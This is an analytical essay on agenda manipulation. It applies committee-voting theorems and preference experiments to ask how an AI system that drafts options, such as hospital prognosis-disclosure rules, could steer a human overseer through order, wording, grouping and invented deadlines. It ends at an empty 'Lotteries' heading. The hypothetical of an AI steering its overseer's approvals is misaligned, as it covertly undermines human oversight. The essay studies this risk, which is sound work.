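# Agenda manipulation of decision-makers with unresolved value conflicts

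## The question and the ideas it needs

Agenda manipulation means steering a decision by controlling which choices people face, and in what order and form, without changing what they believe about the options. Political scientists have studied it mostly in committees and legislatures, where a chair may decide which proposals come to a vote first. It might also work on a single person who has conflicting values and has not settled how much each should count. AI systems have made this a practical worry, because they now draw up many of the options that people approve or reject.

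Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to talk with patients about their test results. An AI system has drafted three rules for how the assistant should tell a patient about a grave prognosis. Under rule P, the assistant says everything at once. Under rule Q, it tells the patient gradually, with support. Under rule R, it waits until the patient asks. The person who must approve one of these rules cares about honesty, kindness and the patient's own choice. P looks best for honesty, Q for kindness and R for choice. She has not worked out how much of one value she would give up for more of another, and the hospital wants an answer this week.

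She is an *overseer*, a person who approves, rejects or ranks what an AI system proposes. She has an *unresolved value conflict*, meaning that her values favour different options and she has not settled how to weigh them against each other. The *agenda* is the set of choices she faces, together with their order, wording and grouping. The *agenda setter* is whoever decides the agenda, in this case the AI system that drafted the rules.

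### What overseers do, and why AI systems prepare their options

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. In one of their examples, an AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist reads the scan, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. That case has a correct answer, because the patient either has a bleed or does not. But Gaube and colleagues also count judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. The prognosis rule is closer to those judgments, because the overseer has no comparable fact to check her answer against.

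*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common scheme with three levels of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The hospital's overseer approves only the rule, but the assistant will then apply it in every such conversation, so a small influence on that approval would affect many patients.

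One good reason to let an AI system draft the options is that it can help people make better decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players who chose from a shortlist of actions made by an AI agent did about 30% better than players on their own, and over 2% better than the agent did by itself. The game had a score, so "better" did not depend on the player's values. Nobody can score P, Q and R that way without first settling the weights that the overseer has left open.

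In some workplaces, the AI system's output already frames the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, found that in all five of its management cases the AI output had become the default around which people organised their work. One participant called the AI recommendation "the starting point". The five cases illustrate the pattern but are too few to show how common it is. In healthcare, by contrast, the AI systems studied worked as assistants, and one participant still described the human as the gold standard.

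Formal authority therefore may not settle who is in charge. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can stay responsible for the final decision while the system shifts that person's attention and confidence. Much of the writing on this concerns over-reliance, where people defer to a machine's recommendation when they should not. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems stay aware of that tendency. Agenda manipulation is a different problem because it does not need a recommendation. The system selects the questions even when the overseer answers every one of them without deferring to it.

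### Order, wording and grouping

The agenda setter has three levers. *Order* is the sequence in which options or questions arrive. The system could list P first, or it could ask the overseer to decide between P and Q before it brings up R. *Wording* is the choice among accurate descriptions of the same thing. Rule R can be described as "patients hear nothing until they ask" or as "patients decide when to hear", and both are accurate. *Grouping* is the choice of which options appear together. Showing P beside R, with Q on a later page, may make the decision look like one between telling and not telling, while showing P beside Q may make it look like one about pace.

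In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, the economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) define a *frame* as observable information that affects a choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and an online shop's default option. They also describe a chooser who sees some options in a first batch, takes the best of them if it is good enough, and otherwise picks from a second batch. Such grouping can affect the choice even though every option is available.

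Leaving an option out is a cruder method. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) describes tutoring software that lets a student ask for a hint, try another step or give up, but does not list asking a teacher or opening a textbook among the options. An agenda setter who can delete Q can obviously stop the overseer from approving it. It is more interesting when all three rules remain available to her and the arrangement of the agenda still determines which one she approves.

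None of this requires a lie or a new argument. The overseer could check a lie, such as the claim that no patient has ever complained about rule R when many have, and she could weigh a new argument, such as evidence that patients remember more when they hear bad news in stages. But a change of order gives her nothing to check, and every sentence in front of her may be true. The political scientist William Riker coined the word *heresthetic* for winning by setting up the choices that others face, and contrasted it with rhetoric. Riker (1991) wrote that rhetoric works by persuasion, whereas with heresthetic "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all".

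The distinction between a frame and relevant information is not always clear. Salant and Rubinstein warn that what accompanies a set of options is sometimes relevant to judging them, and in that case it is not a frame. If the overseer has good reason to think that the system lists the safest rule first, the order gives her information, and she is right to respond to it. Nobody can present three rules without some order, wording and grouping, so an agenda is not manipulative merely because it had an influence. What does make it manipulative is discussed later.

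### Three conditions that look alike

An overseer who hesitates between P and Q might be in any of several states, and they call for different remedies.

She may have an answer about how honesty weighs against kindness but not yet know what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* calls this kind of gap uniquely resolvable, meaning that there is exactly one way to fill it, which she may discover through reflection or self-observation. If the agenda leads her to R when her considered answer would have been Q, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

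She may instead have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options, she ranks neither above the other and does not consider them equally good. In that case, she has no hidden ranking to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person could fill in several ways from gaps that nobody can fill because the advantages on each side cannot be measured on one scale. If the agenda leads this overseer to R rather than Q, it is much harder to say what went wrong, since her present values did not rank Q higher.

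Two options can be unranked without being tied. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends this with what she calls the small improvement argument in *Hard Choices* (2017), an article that shares its title with a book by Isaac Levi discussed below. The argument applies to the prognosis rules. Suppose the overseer judges neither P nor Q better, but is sure that adding a written summary for the family would make Q slightly better. Call the improved version Q+. If P and Q were exactly tied, Q+ would have to be better than P as well. But she may still find neither Q+ nor P better, because a written summary does not settle how honesty weighs against kindness. In that case, P and Q were not tied.

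Or she may have a *preference cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when she compares them in pairs. She has a firm view about every pair, but no option is best because each loses to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the other two colours equally attractive. Three values could produce a cycle among the three prognosis rules in the same way, with a different value deciding each pair, though whether they do depends on how the overseer combines them.

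These conditions are easy to confuse from the outside. Suppose an experimenter makes an overseer with incomplete preferences choose between each pair of three rules, and she flips a coin every time. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, so a quarter of the time she will appear to have cyclic preferences when she has no preferences among the rules. Repeating the questions would help, since a real cycle should recur and the results of coin flips should not. Offering a small improvement to one option, as in Chang's argument, would also help. An overseer who merely had not thought enough should answer more consistently after more thought.

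Ignorance of the facts is also distinct from value conflict. Levi's chapter *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict* describes a physician who believes abortion is wrong except to prevent the mother's death or serious physical harm to her, and who does not know whether a particular mother will die. The physician lacks a medical fact but has no conflicting commitments. Similarly, if an overseer would approve Q if she knew that gradual telling reduced distress, a trial would help her more than moral reflection.

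### Choosing while the conflict is still open

One response is that the overseer should work out what she values before choosing, and then pick the rule that does best. The American philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed, at least about cases where she cannot wait. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) rejected the standard assumption that there is always a single ranking of the options behind competing values. He held that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values, and that they can do so rationally. The act they choose only has to be *admissible*, which roughly means that it comes out best under at least one weighting of values that they have not ruled out.

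Levi thought of values as constraints on how a person may rank options, most of which leave much of the ranking open. In the chapter *Value Structures*, he gives the example of a man who owes money and accepts that he should repay it. That commitment ranks paying, whether in cash or by cheque, above not paying, but it doesn't rank cash against cheque or make them equal. When two commitments clash, Levi advises suspending judgment between them, much as a scientist might between rival hypotheses. He regarded this suspension as temporary. In *Conflict and Inquiry* he took up the philosopher John Dewey's view that such clashes prompt people to examine and revise their values.

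Inquiry takes time, though. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) deals with decisions that people must make with no opportunity for further inquiry. The chooser must take an admissible option, but her values do not require any particular one.

An agenda setter might exploit the latitude that the word "optional" allows. If P, Q and R are all admissible for the overseer, she may rationally approve any of them, and something other than her values will settle which. That could be a coin toss, her mood, or the order in which the system showed her the rules. In the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge*, Levi applies his test to the options that a person recognises as available, so a system that drafts the list also has some influence over which options the test covers.

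Chang disputes that choosing in this position is rational. She argues that if two options were truly incomparable, a person could only "plump" for one of them, which is not an exercise of reason. In her view, the options in typical hard choices are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The dispute matters for what an overseer should say about her choice afterwards, but it matters less for whether someone can steer her, since on both accounts the merits of the rules do not determine a single winner. The overseer's position is not unusual. The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) suggest that many everyday choices are hard to explain and predict because researchers assume that all values can be measured on a common scale.

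### Counting the outcomes within reach

We can make the vague worry about AI systems and overseers testable by asking how many outcomes the agenda setter can reach when the person and the options are fixed and only the agenda changes.

The notation of Salant and Rubinstein makes this exact. Let A be the set of options, here P, Q and R, and let f be one way of presenting them. Write c(A, f) for the option that the person chooses from A under presentation f. Then collect every option that she would choose under some presentation:

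C(A) = {x | c(A, f) = x for some f}

We need to find the size of C(A). If it is one, the agenda makes no difference to her. If it is three, whoever sets the agenda could get any of the rules approved, provided they know which presentation leads to which choice.

That proviso matters because an agenda setter needs to know how the frame affects the choice, and Salant and Rubinstein point out that C(A) leaves this information out. An overseer whose answers vary unpredictably has a large C(A), but nobody can use it to steer her.

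A high count also does not show that unresolved values are the cause. Another of their examples, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, is a person who reads down a list and takes the first option above some threshold, or the last option if none passes. The list-maker can get any of the three rules chosen by putting it at the top if all of them pass, or at the bottom if none does. The count is three in both cases, yet this person may have no value conflict, only a habit of stopping early. To show that unresolved conflict causes the effect, a test would have to compare people who have settled the weights with people who have not.

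Testing the same overseer on the same three rules in a different order is also difficult in practice, because she may remember the first test. Most experiments therefore give different agendas to different groups, but group totals don't show how many people the order affects. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose P under one order and 40 of a similar 100 do under another. Perhaps the order changes the answers of only 20 people in each hundred. But the totals would be the same if it changed everyone's answer, with 60 people moving away from P and 40 moving towards it.

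## What theorems about committees say an agenda setter can achieve

Theorists can work out on paper which outcomes a committee's agenda setter can achieve. They assume that every member has a complete and consistent ranking of the options, then determine what the group would choose under each agenda. The agenda can still decide the result, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's own preferences do.

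Suppose three doctors must choose one of the prognosis rules by majority vote. The first ranks them P, Q, R from best to worst, the second Q, R, P, and the third R, P, Q. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. If the chair puts two rules to a vote and sets the winner against the third, the rule that enters last always wins. So the chair can get P by holding it back until Q has beaten R, and can get Q or R in the same way.

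A sequence like this, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option, is called an *amendment agenda*. Anglo-American legislatures generally use this type, according to Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015).

### McKelvey's theorems

A cycle among three options might be bad luck, but the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that cycles are the normal case in a much larger class of decisions. He used a spatial model, in which each option is a point in a space whose dimensions are the issues, such as how early to tell a patient and how much detail to give. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

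On a single dimension, the ideal point of the median voter beats everything else, so the agenda setter has no cycle to exploit. With two or more dimensions, an unbeaten point almost never exists. McKelvey proved that without one, a chain of majority votes leads from any point in the space to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided no two people's preferences coincide locally.

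Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain geometrically why a cycle would spread over the whole space instead of staying in one corner, for two dimensions and an odd number of voters. A *median line* has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the status quo is on one side of the line, its mirror image is the same distance straight across on the other. A proposal just short of the mirror image is closer than the status quo to every ideal point on the line or beyond it. The voters with those ideal points are a majority, so the proposal passes.

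The effect of such steps depends on whether all the median lines meet at one point. If they do, the mirror image is exactly as far from that point as the status quo was, and a proposal just short of it is slightly closer. Votes can then only move the outcome towards the meeting point, which no proposal beats. If the lines do not all meet at one point, at least one has the status quo and the centre of the voters on the same side, and reflecting the status quo across that line moves it further from the centre. The setter can repeat this with a suitable line each time until the status quo is far out. One more vote then brings it back to whatever point the setter wanted, because a point far enough from the centre loses to any point much closer in.

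Feld and his co-authors list the theorem's assumptions, which strongly favor the agenda setter. The setter knows every voter's preferences, and voters will back a proposal they only barely prefer. They vote on each pair of proposals as if it were the last, either because they do not think ahead or because the setter reveals proposals one at a time. The setter can have the status quo enter the voting first, and can use as many proposals as necessary, however far apart they are.

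### An example with four options

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The status quo is z, and the setter proposes options but does not vote.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |
| Setter | w | x | y | z |

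Suppose first that the voters do not look ahead. The group starts at z, the setter's least favourite option. The setter proposes y, which beats z with the votes of voters 2 and 3. Next the setter proposes x, which beats y with the votes of voters 1 and 2. Finally the setter proposes w, the setter's favourite, which beats x with the votes of voters 1 and 3. In each vote, a majority got the option it preferred.

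Yet all three voters rank w below z, so w would have lost by three votes to none if the setter had proposed it at the start. Economists call an option like w *Pareto dominated*, meaning here that another available option is better for every voter. McKelvey had noted in 1979 that agendas can lead to such options.

### Voters who look ahead

The natural remedy is for voters to think about where each vote leads. Suppose the setter has to announce the list y, x, w in advance and stick to it. The voters will accept y but then refuse x and stay at y, because accepting x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w.

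A setter who expects this will write a different list, the best available being x followed by y. If the voters accept x in the first vote, it beats y in the second. If they reject x, y beats z in the second. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending at x and ending at y. A majority prefers x to y, so x passes even though z would beat it in a direct vote between the two.

The setter cannot get w with any fixed list. Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that under a fixed amendment agenda, voters who look ahead never end up at an option that the status quo *covers*. One option beats another if a majority prefers it. The first covers the second if it beats the second and every option that beats the first also beats the second. Here z beats w, and the only option that beats z is y, which also beats w, so z covers w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z and loses to x.

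The limit restricts the chair less in a short cycle. With the three doctors, no rule covers another, and foresight only changes which order produces which winner. Suppose the chair sets Q against R and then the winner against P. Doctors who look ahead see that Q would lose to P and that R would beat P. The first vote is therefore really a choice between P and R, and a majority votes for R. The chair can still get any of the three rules by changing which one comes last.

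The limit also depends on the type of agenda. In what Miller calls a successive agenda, more common in continental European parliaments, voting ends as soon as a proposal passes. Suppose the setter announces the order w, x, y. If voters rejected both w and x, y would beat z. Knowing this, they would accept x in the second vote, so they accept w in the first. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* makes the general point that earlier theorists had considered only amendment agendas, and that agendas have more influence on the outcome, even with strategic voters, once all the types that parliaments commonly use are allowed.

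### Choosing each proposal as the votes come in

A fixed list is an odd assumption for many real agendas, because a committee chair can usually see how a vote went before deciding what to propose next. Ali and colleagues asked what happens when the setter has this freedom, which they call real-time agenda control. It also has a disadvantage for the setter, because voters will not believe a promise to make a later proposal if the setter would rather make a different one when the time comes.

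In the four-option example, the setter now gets w, even though every voter looks ahead perfectly. The reasoning starts from the last of three votes. If z is still the status quo at that point, the setter proposes y, the only option that beats it. If the status quo is y, the setter proposes x, and if it is x, the setter proposes w.

Now suppose two votes are left, the status quo is z, and the setter proposes y. Voters know that if they accept y, the last vote will replace it with x, and if they refuse, the last vote will replace z with y. A majority prefers x to y, so y passes and the final outcome is x. If the status quo is y with two votes left, the same reasoning gives w as the final outcome.

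In the first vote, the setter again proposes y against z. Accepting y leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they pass y, and the group adopts w two votes later. The table shows the final outcome from each status quo.

| Status quo | Outcome with 1 vote left | With 2 votes left | With 3 votes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
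| w | w | w | w |

In the first vote, voter 1 is right to choose y, her least favourite, over z, her favourite. Voting for z would not save it, because voters 2 and 3 would replace it with y in the last vote if it were still there. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer z to w, but to keep z they would have to agree that voter 3 will turn down y, her own favourite, in the last vote. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken the setter.

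The economists also leave open what happens when voters look only part of the way ahead. They suspect that the outcome depends on what kind of limited foresight people have and on whether it differs between voters, even though voters with no foresight and voters with perfect foresight both end up at w by the same sequence of proposals.

### When the setter is sure to win

The example works because the decision is what Ali and colleagues call *manipulable*. This means that for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer, so the setter can always find a next step. They prove that with a finite list of options, no ties in anyone's ranking, and enough votes, the setter gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. One vote fewer than the number of options is always enough.

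Without manipulability, the setter can get stuck. Suppose the majority's preferences in the example are changed so that x beats both w and z, and w beats y. A setter who starts from z and proposes in real time can now get only x. She would do better if she could commit in advance to proposing w and then y, because the voters would accept w to avoid y, and x would never come up. Without that commitment, the voters know that she would propose x in the second vote, so they refuse w in the first.

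When there are only a few options, manipulability depends on how the members rank them. Ali and colleagues prove that it holds almost surely in spatial models with three or more dimensions if people prefer whatever is closer to their ideal points. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as four people's ideal points (possibly including the setter's) lying on the same plane.

The proof starts from any policy that falls short of the setter's ideal and considers small moves at right angles to the direction of that ideal. Such a move leaves the setter only slightly worse off. In three dimensions these moves form a plane, and outside the exceptional cases, a majority likes at least one of them. The setter picks that move and tilts it slightly towards her ideal, so that both she and the majority gain.

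This fails with one dimension, because every policy between the setter's ideal and the median voter's is a dead end. It fails with two dimensions whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals. The setter therefore has a reason to attach a third issue to a decision about two, even if the third is already settled exactly as she wants. For the prognosis rules, a proposal about timing and detail could also reopen the question of who is in the room. Allowing proposals to include transfers of money between members has a similar effect. Three rounds of voting are then enough for the setter under any rule that requires a majority of two-thirds or less.

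### How much the voters disagree

In practice, some disagreements are more useful to the setter than others, although these theorems make them all look equally useful. Feld and his co-authors measure disagreement with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If all the median lines meet at one point, the yolk is that point and no cycle exists. The larger the yolk's radius, r, the further the voters are from having an unbeaten option.

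One vote can move the outcome at most 2r away from the centre of the yolk, so k votes can move it at most 2kr. Under a fixed amendment agenda with voters who look ahead, the maximum is 4r, however long the agenda is. If the status quo must enter the voting last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires, the maximum is 2r. A setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the status quo in at most two votes.

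Even these maximums are hard to reach, because to get close to 2r per vote, the setter has to make proposals that jump back and forth across the space by ever greater distances. A rule or custom may limit how far a proposal can be from the status quo. In one of Feld and colleagues' calculations, the yolk has a radius of 1 and proposals must be within 6 units of the status quo. A single vote can still move the outcome from 2 units from the centre to 4, but from 10 units it can only reach about 10.6, and from 30 only about 30.2.

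Ali and colleagues stress that a real-time setter gets her ideal even when the voters largely agree with each other and she wants something far from all of them. Both results are correct, because theirs allows for as many votes as it takes. If the yolk has a radius of 1, the status quo is at its centre and the setter's ideal is 40 units away, she needs at least 20 votes. A legislature would rarely hold 20 votes on one matter, though an overseer might well answer 20 questions from an AI system in an afternoon. (Whether one person's values can take the place of the voters is a separate question.)

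So the size of the yolk matters a good deal. Feld and his co-authors expect it to be small when there are many voters. They point out that three-voter examples, which are popular because they are easy to draw, make the setter look stronger than usual. The worked example above has three voters. The same cycle can occur in larger groups, but the example doesn't show how often.

### Deadlines

The real-time result also holds only if there is a last vote. In the four-option example, the setter could move the group from y to x in the final vote because everyone knew that x would then stand. If she can always reopen the matter, nobody will believe that x will stand.

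Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014) modelled agendas without a deadline. Ali and colleagues rerun their own example under Anesi and Seidmann's rules, in which the process ends only when the setter proposes the status quo or loses a vote. From x, the setter would still propose w and win. Voters at y therefore expect that accepting x would lead to w. A majority prefers y to w, so they reject x and the group stays at y. Starting from z, then, the setter gets y, the same outcome a single vote would have given her.

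More generally, with a finite list of options and no ties in the rankings, the setter never does better with unlimited reconsideration than with a single vote, and sometimes does worse. She does best with several votes and a fixed end. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter gains from inventing a deadline where none exists, for example by creating a sense of crisis or tying the decision to something else that has a date. The hospital already has a deadline, because it wants its rule this week.

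Keeping the deadline uncertain may not protect the voters for long. The setter recovers her power if the deadline becomes known with enough votes left, and in decisions that involve transfers, three votes is usually enough. The results without a deadline also assume that reopening a decision takes no time, effort or money and that voters trace the consequences correctly, which people who are tired of the subject may not do. These conditions matter for any safeguard that relies on letting people revisit a decision.

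### A flying club and some laboratory committees

Theorems cannot show whether real groups behave this way. Michael Levine and Charles Plott had a chance to find out in the 1970s, when their large flying club was about to vote on which aircraft to keep. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that both men had preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut the number of possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about these and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

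A few hundred options are too many to compare in pairs, since 300 fleets would make 44,850 pairs. Somebody has to divide them into groups, perhaps by asking first how many planes the club should have and then which kinds. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) claimed that how a committee's options are grouped strongly influences what it chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically.

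The four-option example shows how much a grouping can do, even though Ali and colleagues did not use it for this purpose. Let the committee first choose between two pairs of options and then choose within the winning pair, and suppose that each voter backs the pair that contains her favourite. There are only three ways to divide four options into pairs:

| First vote | Winning pair | Final choice |
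| --- | --- | --- |
| w and x, or y and z | y and z | y |
| w and z, or x and y | x and y | x |
| x and z, or w and y | x and z | z |

Each division produces a different winner, even though the voters and the four options are the same. If the voters look ahead to what each pair would lead to, the results become y, z and y, so foresight reduces the reachable outcomes from three to two. The setter cannot get their favourite, w, in either case, so a short agenda may give the setter a lot of influence without full control.

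Levine and Plott presented the club's decision as an application of their theory, and tested the theory further in several series of laboratory experiments. They published the work in two papers, one in the *Virginia Law Review* in 1977 and the other in the *American Economic Review* in 1978, which count as one body of evidence. The experiments matter more for the causal claim because the club met only once, under a single agenda. Levine and Plott concluded that it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew the boundaries of that range.

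Plott returned to the subject much later with Brian Merlob in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, which studied a designer who works through subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. In their experiments the designer could move the group's decision towards his own preferences, and game theory predicted the group's choice accurately. The participants thought the procedure was fair.

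## Whether one person's conflicting values act like a committee

The committee theorems apply to an overseer only if her values combine the way votes do. For example, three of her values could take the place of the three doctors who voted on the prognosis rules. On honesty alone, she would rank P first, then Q, then R. On kindness alone, the order would be Q, R, P, and on the patient's own choice alone, it would be R, P, Q.

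Suppose she compares any two rules by asking which one more of her values favour. She takes P over Q because of honesty and choice, Q over R because of honesty and kindness, and R over P because of kindness and choice. That is a preference cycle, and an AI system that presents the rules two at a time can use it exactly as a committee chair would:

| First question | Her answer | Rule held back | What she approves |
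| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q or R | Q | P | P |
| P or R | R | Q | Q |
| P or Q | P | R | R |

As with the doctors, the rule held back until last always wins. Seeing all three rules at once would prevent this, but it would not give her an answer, because each rule ranks first on exactly one value.

Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, describes the same pattern when one person compares three universities on research, teaching and outside impact. Nurmi considers majority rule a natural way to combine criteria of roughly equal importance and sees nothing irrational in the cycle that results.

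Three values produce a cycle only if their rankings conflict in a particular way. If they rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. This is one in 18, the same rate that *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (Butler, 2020) gives for voting. That low rate offers less protection when a system drafts the options, because it can choose which ones to present. With ten candidate rules, it can pick any of 120 sets of three, and at that rate six or seven of them would cycle.

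A longer agenda could do more damage. An overseer who counts values could end up approving a rule that is worse than her original one by every one of her values, as happens to the voters in Ali and colleagues' four-option example.

### What removes the cycle

Suppose she scores the rules instead. For each value, she gives 3 points to the top-ranked rule, 2 to the next and 1 to the last. She weights honesty at 0.5, kindness at 0.3 and the patient's choice at 0.2.

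| | Honesty (0.5) | Kindness (0.3) | Choice (0.2) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |

P now wins whichever pair comes first. Three numbers cannot form a cycle, so the system gains nothing by holding a rule back.

Weighting the values does not by itself remove the cycle. Suppose honesty has a weight of 0.4 and the other two values have 0.3 each, and each value casts its weight as votes in every comparison. P beats Q by 0.7 to 0.3, Q beats R by the same margin, and R beats P by 0.6 to 0.4. The cycle remains as long as every value has less than half the total weight. It disappears when each rule keeps its own score from one comparison to the next. If the overseer ranked the rules afresh for each pair, she would be counting votes again.

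Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, state the condition more generally. A person's choices will be transitive (free of cycles) if she values each option without reference to the others, or if she compares options one attribute at a time and gives larger differences roughly proportional weight. Counting values is far from proportional, since a huge advantage in honesty counts no more than a tiny one. So the analogy with a committee holds only if the overseer counts her values instead of trading them off at steady rates.

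A test could show whether the overseer scores the rules or counts how many values favour each one. With equal weights, all three rules score 2, and an observer might mistake this tie for a cycle. Suppose Q is then improved slightly, for example by adding the written summary for the family. An overseer who scores the rules will now choose Q from any agenda, but one who counts values will still choose P over Q, because honesty and choice still favour P.

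Counting can also go wrong with only two options and no cycle. In Nurmi's adaptation of Ostrogorski's paradox, one person compares two candidates, X and Y, on three issues and by five criteria. Each cell shows the better candidate.

| | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Better on more issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
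| Negotiation skills | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political network | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Better by more criteria | Y | Y | Y | |

X wins on three of the five criteria (rows), but Y wins on all three issues (columns). An AI system summarising this comparison could therefore get either candidate chosen by deciding whether to report it by criterion or by issue. Counting all 15 cells together gives Y a nine-to-six win, so once again the agenda setter can influence the result because the counting is done in stages.

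### How far apart the options can be

Even an overseer who chooses by counting how many of her perspectives favor each option may cycle only among certain options. Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in one's head as a source of nearly transitive individual preferences*, apply the spatial model of a committee to one person. They imagine a person who has an ideal point for each perspective she can take and prefers whichever option is closer to most of those points. They call her equivalent of the yolk, which measured disagreement among voters, her *shell*.

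If the shell has radius r, she always prefers one option to another that is more than 2r further from the shell's centre. Her preferences can therefore cycle only among options at about the same distance from the centre. For them to cycle among three options at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the middle of the triangle must also lie less than 2r from the shell's centre. Feld and Grofman expect r to be small for most people, which would make those people's preferences nearly transitive.

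They offer no measurements of r, and it may not be small in the cases that matter here. A yolk tends to shrink as the number of voters grows, and a person with three conflicting values corresponds to a committee of only three. She would also find it hard to choose between options at similar distances from her centre, and a system that drafts the options can look for such cases. Still, if the rules differ by degrees and her perspectives are close together, the system has much less room to steer her choice than the table of P, Q and R suggests.

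### Marriage partners and crimes

The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that circular preferences should appear when people judge by many criteria. He looked for cycles of this kind in real people, in an experiment that Moscati (2004) describes in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*. Sixty-two college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners x, y and z. The partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth, the same arrangement as the three prognosis rules. The students saw the partners in pairs, at different times, and could not declare a tie.

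Seventeen of the 62 students (27%) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May attributed these cycles to students choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. The other 45 students' choices did not form a cycle, even though the case was built to produce one.

Another early experiment only appears to contradict this. Andreas Papandreou and his collaborators had 18 students choose between bundles of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert against two of each. They tested a probabilistic version of transitivity and could not reject it in at least 704 of 810 cases. But each set of bundles traded off only two activities. With two criteria, every comparison is either unanimous or tied, so counting the criteria that favor each bundle could not have produced a cycle.

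In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose reported a study of moral judgments in which 74 students decided which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair in a list of 13, and did so again two months later. Moscati gives the totals as 341 circular patterns in the first round and 336 in the second, or between four and five per student in each round. More than 90% of the patterns from the first round did not recur in the second, and Rose attributed these to carelessness. The rest involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together, and he thought the students were indifferent between them and chose at random.

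Rose's students could not say "neither", though, so indifference is only one possible explanation for their answers. Someone with incomplete preferences would also answer such questions arbitrarily. Either way, an agenda setter can make little use of cycles that do not recur.

### Slips and wavering

A person with a consistent ranking will sometimes appear to have cyclic preferences through error. Suppose the overseer ranks P above Q above R, but answers each question wrongly with independent probability e. Her answers form a cycle if she is wrong only about P against R, or wrong about both of the other pairs but not that one. The total probability is e(1 − e). If e is 10%, 9% of her sets of three answers will form cycles, and 90% of those cycles will run in the same direction.

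If people slip equally often on every question, the figure cannot exceed 25%, but it can go higher if P against R is confusing and the other questions are easy. An experimenter therefore cannot just compare the number of cycles with a fixed benchmark, and has to find out how often people slip on each question by asking it more than once.

May asked his 62 students to make each choice only once, and 17 of them cycled in the direction he predicted. If they had all flipped coins, about eight would have done so, and 17 or more would have done so in only about one in 800 such experiments. Wavering explains the result much better than coin flips. Suppose that a student doesn't count criteria but goes by whichever one comes to mind, with each equally likely every time. Intelligence and wealth favour x over y, so the student picks x two times in three. The same holds for y over z and for z over x,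 so the student gives all three answers with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. Among 62 students, that would produce about 18 cycles in the predicted direction. Butler and Pogrebna use the same example to show how cycles can arise from rankings that are each transitive.

An overseer with an unresolved value conflict may well waver like this. The AI system would then have only part of a committee chair's power, because it could raise the odds of P a good deal but couldn't guarantee the result. If the system asks about Q and R first, Q wins two times in three. P then wins two times in three if it faces Q, and one time in three if it faces R. Overall, the overseer approves P five times in nine, compared with one time in three if she had seen all the rules together and followed a single value.

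### Lotteries

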